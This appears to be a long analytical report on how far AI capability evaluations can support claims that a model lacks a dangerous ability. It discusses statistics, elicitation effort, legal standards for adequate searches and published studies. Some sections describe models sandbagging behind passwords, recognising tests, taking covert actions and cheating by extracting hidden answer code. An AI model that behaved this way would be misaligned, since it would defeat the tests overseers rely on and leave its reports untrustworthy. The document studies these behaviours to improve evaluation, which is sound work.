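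Statisticians measure the similarity of results among attempts at the same task by the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the attempts are independent and 1 when they always agree. Most cases fall in between. With m attempts per task, the effective number of attempts is the total divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten attempts per task and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 60 attempts carry about as much information as 32 independent ones.

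Kaur treats that as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. For Model M, the beta-binomial model gives an upper limit of about 7% when ρ is 0.1 and 16% when ρ is 0.5.

Model M's six versions also share one imitation network. If success depends mostly on that network, the testers have something close to a single trial, and one failure leaves an upper limit of 95% on the success rate.

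An expert attacker who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has also run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. According to Kaur, an independent repeat means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the earlier campaign.

Published figures can be hard to interpret when they count prompts rather than responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which found harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. That implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so the report lacks the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

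### When the test misses the ability

More attempts reduce sampling error, the chance that a capable model failed through bad luck, but they don't fix a test that can't reveal the ability. If a quirk of the imitation network blocks the one route Model M would have found, 6,000 failures are no more informative than 60. The same is true if the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly or the model was sandbagging.

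The chance that a model has an ability despite failing a test for it depends on how often the test detects that ability. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have the ability, and a test detects it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test misses 60 of the 300, and the other 700 models correctly fail. Of the 760 models that fail, 60 have the ability, or 7.9%. If the test detects the ability only half the time, 150 of the 850 that fail have it, or 17.6%.

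If reviewers thought beforehand that Model M had a 30% chance of having the ability, a negative result from the weaker test should lower their estimate to nearly 18%. Running the same test again won't help if it would miss the ability for the same reason. A second test with unrelated blind spots would help a great deal. Negative results from two such tests of the better kind would lower the estimate from 30% to 1.7%.

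Testers seldom know their detection rate. Kaur recommends running the same test on a model known to have the ability, as a positive control. Model M's testers could try Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI judged capable of such attacks. If it also failed to steal the records, the imitation network would probably be at fault. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Even a measured rate could be too high for the new model, which might recognise the test and hold back when the reference model did not.

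How much a failure lowers the odds of danger also depends on the false-alarm rate. If a procedure draws out apparently harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failure cuts the odds ninefold. If the rate for safe models is 85%, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. When a red team reports a 90% success rate against dangerous models, readers also need the rate for safe models to interpret a failure.

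*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) extends this reasoning to models that keep improving. It places dangers on a single scale of severity and gives the tests a sensitivity, r, at each point on it. Evaluators estimate a model's danger by the most severe thing they have caught it doing, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. If r is constant and the model has moved a distance d past a threshold, the chance that no test has revealed the crossing is e^(−rd), which is 37% when rd is 1.

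Sparse testing at the severe end of the scale therefore delays finding out that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova and colleagues advise dividing money between tests near the models' current level and tests for more severe dangers. Their single scale is a strong simplification because AI abilities develop unevenly, and they concede that r is usually difficult to estimate. Their model is more useful for comparing testing plans than for assigning a probability to a particular declaration.

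### What no number of attempts can show

The executive who signed off on Model M said that it "cannot" break into a small company's network, which is a stronger claim than saying it has a low success rate. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) proves that the two kinds of claim behave very differently.

They begin with average performance in several settings, which for Model M might be several kinds of company network. If the settings have nothing in common, the testing required grows in proportion to their number. If they overlap, testers can draw cases from one shared pool and reweight the results for each setting. The number of tests needed is then of the order of

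(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where m is the number of settings, ε the error the testers will accept, δ the chance they will accept of exceeding it, and V a measure of how far the settings depart from the shared pool. With good overlap, adding settings costs little, because m appears only inside the logarithm.

Failing to find dangerous behavior in a large sample of inputs doesn't show that no input triggers it. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and a model behaves dangerously on a block of 1,001 of them. A tester who doesn't know where the block is and tries a million inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of hitting it, so the results will almost certainly look the same as those for a model with no dangerous inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that any evaluator who can only submit inputs and read outputs faces this problem, even one who chooses each input based on earlier answers,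 unless the number of tries is enormous.

The proof concerns Boolean circuits, which are simple networks of logic gates. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for the neural networks behind language models but have not proved them. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which the dangerous inputs are hidden at random. A general skill such as hacking would normally show up across many related tasks, but a model trained to reveal an ability only after a secret password would be much closer to the worst case. The impossibility result also does not hold for some restricted kinds of program. For example, if a program is known to be either right on every input or wrong on exactly half of them, a few random tests would expose any errors.

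Wu and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state what they assume about the family of tasks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the related point, without the mathematics, that a score supports predictions about other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set. Model M's developer could defend the claim that the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts like those tested. To claim that the model cannot succeed, the developer needs the rest of the inability argument.

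### A null result that leaves a large effect open

Some evaluations compare two groups of people instead of counting a model's own successes, and it is even easier to read too much into a finding of "no difference" in these. For example, in the laboratory trial of 153 novices that CSIS cited, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), one group had the internet and the other had the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

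The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

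The trial was large enough for the success rates its designers expected, which were 18.8% without AI and slightly more than double that, 40.4%, with it. The tasks proved much harder than that, and nine completions are too few for a precise comparison. The interval includes even the doubling that the trial was designed to detect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

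The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval, but the two intervals measure different things.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Other results also suggest that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

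The trial thus did not establish that the model gives novices no serious help with viruses, though that is a defensible best guess from its results. The trial better supports the claim that mid-2025 models probably raised a novice's success rate on a typical task by less than 2.6 times. Whether that counts as serious help depends on the developer's threshold. The claim also covers only people who used AI as these participants did, after four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

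## How hard evaluators must search

A determined attacker could spend months learning to get more out of a model than the novices in the virus trial did. Before anyone relies on a model's failure on a test, someone has to decide how hard testers should try to elicit the capability.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind wanted testers to find the score a model could reach with about as much extra work as a motivated bad actor would put in. But testers can always find some way to raise a score, so they have no clear point at which to stop, and DeepMind concluded that the right amount of effort "remains an open question". Later research has measured how much extra effort adds to scores but has not settled how much effort is enough.

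### What extra effort adds

The easiest technique is to change the prompt, for example by rewording the request or telling the model to reason step by step. Small details in the prompt can matter. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

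Tools and scaffolding can add far more. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Researchers on the Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to show how badly a low score can understate a model's abilities.

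A different scaffold can also lower a model's measured performance. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold but under an hour with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, though METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks. Testers therefore have to compare several setups rather than assume that the developer's is best.

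*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured how repeated attempts and more computation affect scores. Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five general benchmarks tested, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, scores rose by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when it was not. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test without feedback may understate what an attacker could do.

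Larger token budgets had much less consistent effects, as the averages across six models show:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
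| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Using about 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing to scores on HealthBench, while using about 80 times the usual budget added 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Testers can't know in advance which pattern a dangerous capability will follow. The evidence so far suggests that hacking performance keeps improving with larger budgets. All ten models that AISI ran on 71 self-contained hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and three of the five it ran on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million.

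Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a small fixed budget leaves more of a model's ability unmeasured with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that work on any benchmark, and they regard the gains they measured as a lower bound on what elicitation can add.

Testers can also alter the model. They can remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, and they can fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further to attempt the task properly. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, one good worked example was often enough to restore most of an ability that the researchers had trained a model to hide.

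*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR experiments from 2024 in which changes in elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changes of model version. It concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only one testing setup if it leaves out the elicitation.

### When testers may stop

Testers could search as hard as the likely attacker would, search harder than that, match the best published methods, continue until more effort brings no gain, or spend a fixed budget. All five rules are hard to apply when the attacker is a well-funded government or a stranger who downloads a model's published weights and can retrain it for years.

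Matching the attacker is the rule closest to what several developers promise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares twelve companies' safety policies. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what it expects attackers to do, and Microsoft wants testers to extrapolate to attackers' resources. This rule limits how much testers must do, but only if they know who the attacker is. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and a tester can't work out from "well-resourced" whether to allow five attempts or a hundred. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker.

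Zhang proposes that developers write down a profile of the attacker before testing, covering skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. One example is a radicalised microbiology graduate who has months to work but less than $1,000. The graduate already knows the biology, so testers should measure how much the model helps with planning, using trained biologists as volunteers. Another example is a gang of five hackers with plenty of money but only a few days. They know little about their target, so testers should measure how much the model speeds up their research on it. If a policy described both attackers only as "moderately capable", testers would miss this difference.

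Even with a precise profile of the attacker, testers need to make more attempts than the attacker could. To show that an attacker with 50 attempts has less than a 10% chance of success, they need 1,422 failures in a row, about 28 times the attacker's number of attempts.

The cost of those failures depends on the price of computation. Zhang gives a price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights are public. An attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost at most about $300, so the attacker's 50 attempts would cost $15,000 and the testers' 1,422 about $427,000. A large developer can afford that for one capability, but not 28 times as many attempts as a government.

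Barnett and Thiergart want testers to outperform attackers. They think this is feasible against amateurs, because testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training. DeepMind considered putting in more effort than the attacker, adjusted for quality, but thought this "likely too conservative" and a poor use of effort for improving safety. DeepMind is right about skill, since developers have better uses for their best engineers than perfecting attacks that no criminal would attempt. But the arithmetic supports Barnett and Thiergart on the number of attempts, since more attempts mostly require computation.

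Testers can't be sure they have even matched a government attacker's abilities, because those abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart note, reassuringly, that a government with its own experts may find it easier to act directly than to coax help from a model weaker than those experts. They add that this no longer holds once AI offers new abilities or makes attacks much cheaper through automation. Developers can't rely on this reassurance for hacking, because Mythos Preview has taken over a simulated corporate network by itself.

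Publishing a model's weights removes all the testers' advantages, since attackers then have the same model and can also fine-tune it. Before release, a developer can fine-tune the model in the ways attackers are likely to. According to Zhang, OpenAI assessed how well gpt-oss would resist tampering before publishing its weights in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on questions about practical biology. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs $1 million to $10 million, and a developer can spend as much on testing. But testers can only use the training methods available at the time, and people will still have the weights when better methods appear.

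The rule of matching the best published methods is easier for an outsider to check. The EU's Code of Practice combines it with the attacker rule, so elicitation should be state-of-the-art and also match what misusers could do. But the best published method can change suddenly. A tester who used the standard CyberSecEval 2 setup before Naptime appeared would have followed good practice and reported a score of 5%. The rule can also be too lenient towards developers, who may know better, unpublished methods. METR therefore obtained OpenAI's assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to drastically improve GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

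Testing until more effort brings no gain avoids having to guess the attacker's budget. If extra computation really adds nothing, a government's computers won't help it either. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth by comparing the score at the full budget, y(B), with the score at half of it:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Growth counts as weak here if g is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. That is close to the limit of what a typical test can detect. On 71 exercises with five attempts each, 0.3 points is about one extra success. In a looser check of the same kind, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per task and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

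A flat curve shows only that the methods tried have stopped improving the results. Time limits, or software that handles long tasks badly, can flatten a curve even when the model could do better. The reason a curve flattens also matters. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off, but Sonnet 4.5 apparently did so because it couldn't complete the later steps, and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of them. A model that never succeeds, such as Model M, has a flat curve at zero. Model M's testers would need to count the steps it completes to tell whether more computation was bringing it closer to the records.

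A fixed budget is the simplest rule to audit and the easiest way to compare models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range, and note that low-budget results help show what poorly funded attackers could do. But a round number of tokens has no connection to what a government could spend or what people might do with published weights in three years.

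If the attacker could be a capable government or a future owner of published weights, none of these rules can justify declaring a capability absent unless the developer also has a wide margin. Without one, the developer should treat the capability as present. For weaker attackers, the rules work best together. Testers can choose techniques that fit a written attacker profile, add the best methods they know, make many more attempts than the attacker could make, and check whether the results are still improving.

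McFadyen and colleagues give the most useful later answer to DeepMind's question. They want evaluators to report how performance changes with computation instead of giving a single score. Readers could then look up the result for the amount of computation available to the attacker they worry about. The person who signs off on the evaluation still has to choose an amount and defend that choice.

### Whether tests can set an upper limit

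Barnett and Thiergart make the more basic objection that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because further training, better scaffolding or a new way of using the model might turn the failure into a success. Testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have got the best out of a model. Testing component skills separately doesn't solve this, because a model that narrowly fails on every component might pick up what it lacks from material a user puts in the prompt.

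Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

One reply is that a declaration about misuse only needs to cover the abilities that attackers in the threat model could draw out, rather than the model's absolute limit, because a human attacker can't use an ability that no human could find. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, although they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or draw out too little of what a model can do. They don't accept it for AI systems that act on their own, because a model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that its testers never discovered.

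Evaluators can also add a margin of safety, which works when improvements after testing are small or predictable. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score about fourteenfold, which would have exceeded most margins. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that weaker versions of an ability will reliably appear before the dangerous one, since both could appear together.

Clymer and colleagues answer the objection more directly by arguing that testers can train the model on correct examples and test it again. But testers need such examples, and while they have plenty for known software flaws, they have none for a type of attack that nobody has invented.

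Together, the replies support a claim about what named attackers could not get a model to do using methods like those the testers tried, but not the broader claim that the model "cannot" do it under any conditions. When testers fail to find an ability, the strength of that evidence depends on how often they find abilities that are present. Researchers can study this detection rate by hiding a known ability in a model and trying to get it back.

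### Models that hide an ability

A model is sandbagging if it performs below its real ability on a test, whether by its own strategy or because someone trained it to. Greenblatt and colleagues built a simple version in 2024 by training models to do well at a task when the prompt contained a password and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

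On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. But when the examples came from a weaker model that was often wrong, performance stayed well below the hidden level however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests on Claude 3, which had relied on examples from an earlier Claude.

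They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to identify right answers so that training can reward them. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but did worse on mathematics when the model's visible performance was so poor that it rarely produced a right answer to reward. Testers could use this method on Model M because a computer can check whether the model stole the records, but they would struggle to use it on laboratory biology, where checking one answer might take weeks.

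In a harder trial a year later, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, divided researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

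Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on one correct example of the test task brought every sandbagging model back to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. This matters less for a declaration of absence, because the person who signs needs to know how well the model can perform, and a score after training helps to show that whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task as a precaution.

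The fine-tuning examples must come from tasks on which the model is hiding its ability. Both studies found that fine-tuning on other tasks did little. The results may not apply to a model that holds back for reasons of its own, which Taylor and colleagues caution might be harder to unlock than one trained to use a password. Their study had too few models to estimate a detection rate, and both of its sandbagging models came from a single base model. Its tests also had clear right answers, unlike much of the work involved in making a weapon.

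### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI on training models not to take covert actions. In an experimental OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. This suggests that evaluation awareness can grow as a by-product of making a model more capable.

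Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) found that models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. When researchers added or removed remarks in a model's written reasoning that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions changed. The study's main result was that training cut that rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, but afterwards o3 also more often mentioned being tested. The paper acknowledges that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results, and OpenAI also warns that it may have confounded them.

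These were tests of behaviour, so they don't show that recognising a capability test made models do worse on it. A model that knows it is being tested might try harder. The figures also depend on what a model writes down, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of written awareness is weak evidence that a model thought it wasn't being tested.

### When a model cheats

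Cheating raises a different problem, because testers have to decide what a success means. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

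| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A model that breaks into the hidden parts of a test has also shown a skill relevant to a declaration about hacking, even if the testers meant to measure a different one.

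METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is a judgement that the model is not far ahead of its peers, and such a judgement is most likely to be wrong when ability jumps suddenly. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, counting the cheating as success raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and METR's conclusion held either way.

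GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch and report it, which METR found somewhat reassuring. A future model that showed much less misbehaviour might worry METR more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. Evaluators would then need separate evidence that the monitoring still works before relying on a clean result.

### What a sign-off should record about these risks

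Many developers publish too little for anyone to judge how hard they searched. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, examined what eight of them reported about elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts and the use of tools, although OpenAI did not always specify which tests it used them in. The Institute recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4 and three Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have done more than they reported.

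AI companies' advance commitments are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. The grades cover risk management as a whole and measure companies' written promises, which can differ from what the companies do.

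METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a better example for a sign-off to follow. METR listed the ways it might have underestimated the model and what it had done about each. It read the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and found none, but called this evidence weak. It also listed assurances from OpenAI that it said it had relied on but not verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results.

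For a declaration of absence, the person who signs should have at least the following on record:

- whether testers fine-tuned the model on correct examples of the dangerous task, where the examples came from, and how the score changed
- how testers looked for sandbagging and evaluation awareness, how often they found signs of either, and whether their methods had ever caught a model known to be hiding an ability
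- the result with cheating counted as failure and as success, and whether the declaration holds under both
- which assurances about the model's training nobody outside the development team has checked

Model M's developer could produce most of this with fairly little work. Its testers could write a few worked examples of the theft, fine-tune a copy of Model M on them and run the test again. They could also read the transcripts of the original 60 failures for remarks about being tested, and for attempts they marked as failures because Model M got into the records by a forbidden route. If they found even one such attempt, the executive could no longer sign a statement that Model M cannot steal the records.

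## How the law judges whether a search was good enough

Courts often have to decide whether someone who reports finding nothing looked hard enough. In the United States, a government agency may swear that it has no more records on a subject, and a lawyer may certify that a client has handed over its relevant documents. A consultant may report no signs of pollution on a plot of land, and a bank may sell bonds after finding nothing wrong with the company issuing them. Each is in much the same position as the executive who signs off on Model M. The law sets a standard for the search, requires a record of it and imposes consequences for doing it badly, but it doesn't demand certainty.

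### Government records

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. A requester who doubts the agency's answer can sue, and the agency must then show "beyond material doubt" that its search was reasonably calculated to uncover all relevant documents. In *Weisberg v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge McGowan (1983) stressed that the issue is whether the search was adequate, not whether further documents might conceivably exist.

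Harold Weisberg wanted the FBI's laboratory tests on evidence from the assassination of President Kennedy. One missing item was a photographic plate from the analysis of a lead smear on a kerbstone. The FBI admitted that the plate had once existed and guessed that someone had thrown it out when clearing the laboratory. In 1980 the appeals court found this plausible but ruled against the FBI because an agent's sworn statements about his search "do not denote which files were searched or by whom". The agent searched again in 1981. As McGowan recounts, he asked the heads of the laboratory's units where Kennedy material might be, drew their attention to the missing plate and looked everywhere such items could be. The court then ruled for the FBI, although he still hadn't found the plate.

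The FBI still gave the same explanation for the missing plate, but once it had documented a thorough search, it no longer had to prove that the plate never existed or was gone before Weisberg asked for it.

Chief Judge Wald (1990) wrote in *Oglesby v. United States Department of the Army* that the agency's sworn description must give the search terms and the type of search, and state that the agency searched all files likely to hold the records. The State Department had told a journalist that it had no records on a German general turned spymaster, but it swore only that it had searched the record system "most likely" to contain them. Wald held that an agency need not search every system, but that the State Department should at least have explained why no other system was likely to hold the records. Without those details, the requester can't challenge the search and the judge can't assess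 it. The written description matters greatly because judges decide nearly all these cases without a trial, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*.

Agencies must also follow up leads. In *Valencia-Lucena v. United States Coast Guard* (Rogers, 1999), a prisoner asked for pages from a ship's logbook. The Coast Guard told him they might be at a records centre in Georgia, but never searched there. The prisoner also said the ship's captain had brought the logbook to his trial, but the Coast Guard had no record of asking the captain about it. The court ruled against the Coast Guard because its file contained "positive indications of overlooked materials".

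A recent case shows how closely judges read these descriptions. A court had ordered the CIA to search its operational files for 1,400 reported sightings of living American prisoners from the Vietnam War, and for records of reconnaissance and rescue operations. The CIA found nothing. It swore that it had used search terms "such as" "POWs", "Vietnam" and "image". A lower court accepted this description as reasonably detailed, according to the Department of Justice's summary of *Hall v. CIA* (2022). Judge Millett (2025) reversed the decision in *Accuracy in Media v. Central Intelligence Agency*. The listed terms left out "Laos", where some of the sightings had taken place, as well as "sighting" and "rescue". The government could not say whether a search for a plural would also find the singular. The CIA replied that it had listed only some of its terms, but it never disclosed the rest, and Millett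 refused to assume that it had searched more broadly than the record showed.

An agency that loses on this point usually gets another chance. The CIA had to search again or submit a fuller description.

### Documents set aside in a lawsuit

In American civil lawsuits, each side must give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. A lawyer who signs a disclosure under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g) certifies that it is complete and correct to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "formed after a reasonable inquiry". The other side can ignore an unsigned disclosure. If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the court must penalise the signer, the client or both.

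The penalties can be serious. In *Colyer v. City of Chicago* (2016), which arose from a fatal police shooting, the judge ordered a new trial after finding that one city lawyer had failed to make a reasonable inquiry for a recording and that another had deliberately concealed what he knew about it. Sidley's *DR Distributors, LLC v. 21 Century Smoking, Inc* reports penalties under Rule 26(g) and related rules in a 2021 trademark case, in which the lawyers had let their client pick out his own emails and had not checked his work.

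A large company may have millions of documents, so lawyers use keywords or software to decide which ones people should read. The rejected documents are called the null set, and the share of them that are relevant is called elusion. Lawyers estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set.

The federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), required such a sample in a dispute over drug prices. The two sides had agreed to search by keyword. The judge noted that any search will miss some relevant documents, and that a sample of the null set would show roughly how many. The drug company objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample with a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error, which requires about 2,400 documents:

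n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 2,401

Suppose keywords select 200,000 of a company's million documents, leaving a null set of 800,000. Lawyers read 2,400 of those at random and find 24 relevant ones, so the estimated elusion is 1%. That implies about 8,000 missed documents, with a 95% range of roughly 5,000 to 12,000. If the lawyers had found none, the 95% upper limit would still have been about 1,000 missed documents, by the rule of three.

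A search with an elusion of 1% can still miss most of the relevant documents. If 40,000 of the selected documents were relevant, the search found about 83% of all the relevant documents, but if only 2,000 were, it found about 20% with the same elusion. A sample of the null set also can't detect relevant documents that the company never collected, such as messages on an employee's own phone.

Some lawyers object to such scrutiny. Winston & Strawn's *2018 E-Discovery Year in Review* (2019) argues that the party producing the documents is best placed to decide what counts as a reasonable inquiry, and that courts should not interfere unless someone shows that its efforts were inadequate. AI developers could make the same argument, since they know their models better than outsiders do. But an outsider who can't see a sample of what the search missed can rarely show that the search was inadequate.

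### Polluted land

Under the federal Superfund law, the owner of polluted land may have to pay to clean it up even if an earlier owner caused the pollution. Buyers can protect themselves by making "all appropriate inquiries" before they buy. 40 CFR Part 312 lists those inquiries, and the Environmental Protection Agency accepts a technical standard, ASTM E1527-21, as a way to carry them out.

The buyer hires an environmental professional, whose qualifications the regulation defines. This person interviews past and present owners and occupants, studies old maps and photographs, checks government records and inspects the site. The historical research goes back to the first buildings or the first use of the land. The buyer has to consider whether the price is suspiciously low. The regulation requires only information that is publicly available, obtainable within reasonable time and cost, and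 practical to review.

If the professional can't get required information despite a good-faith effort, the regulation calls this a data gap. The report must identify gaps that affect the professional's ability to detect pollution, list the sources consulted to fill them, and comment on how significant the gaps are. For example, a locked building that nobody could enter might be a trivial gap on a farm but a crucial one at a former dry cleaner's.

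The professional then signs a declaration that they are qualified and ​have followed the regulation. The inquiries must take place within a year before the purchase, and the interviews, records checks, inspection and declaration within 180 days before it. A buyer who skips this work or relies on an out-of-date report can lose the protection and become liable for the clean-up.

The standard assessment involves no digging. A professional who reports no "recognized environmental conditions" found no signs of likely pollution through the prescribed inquiries, but the soil could still be polluted. If there are signs, the usual next step is to test soil and groundwater.

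### Selling shares and bonds

Companies that offer securities to the public must file a registration statement describing their business and finances. If the statement contains a serious falsehood or omission, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue the company, its directors, the accountants who certified its figures and the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities). Everyone except the company can escape liability by showing that they made a "reasonable investigation" and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. The Act defines reasonableness as the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property.

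*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) concerned a bowling-alley builder that went bankrupt the year after it sold bonds. The underwriters' lawyer had asked the company's officers sensible questions but had not checked their answers against the company's major contracts. The judge held that underwriters must make some reasonable attempt to verify what a company tells them.

The ruling on BarChris's accountants is even closer to capability testing. Before the sale, one of them had to check whether anything important had changed since the last audit. The firm's written plan for this review met professional standards, but it gave him no defence because he skipped some of its steps and spent too little time on the rest. The judge wrote that the accountant got answers that satisfied him and "did nothing to verify them", despite danger signals in the documents he had read.

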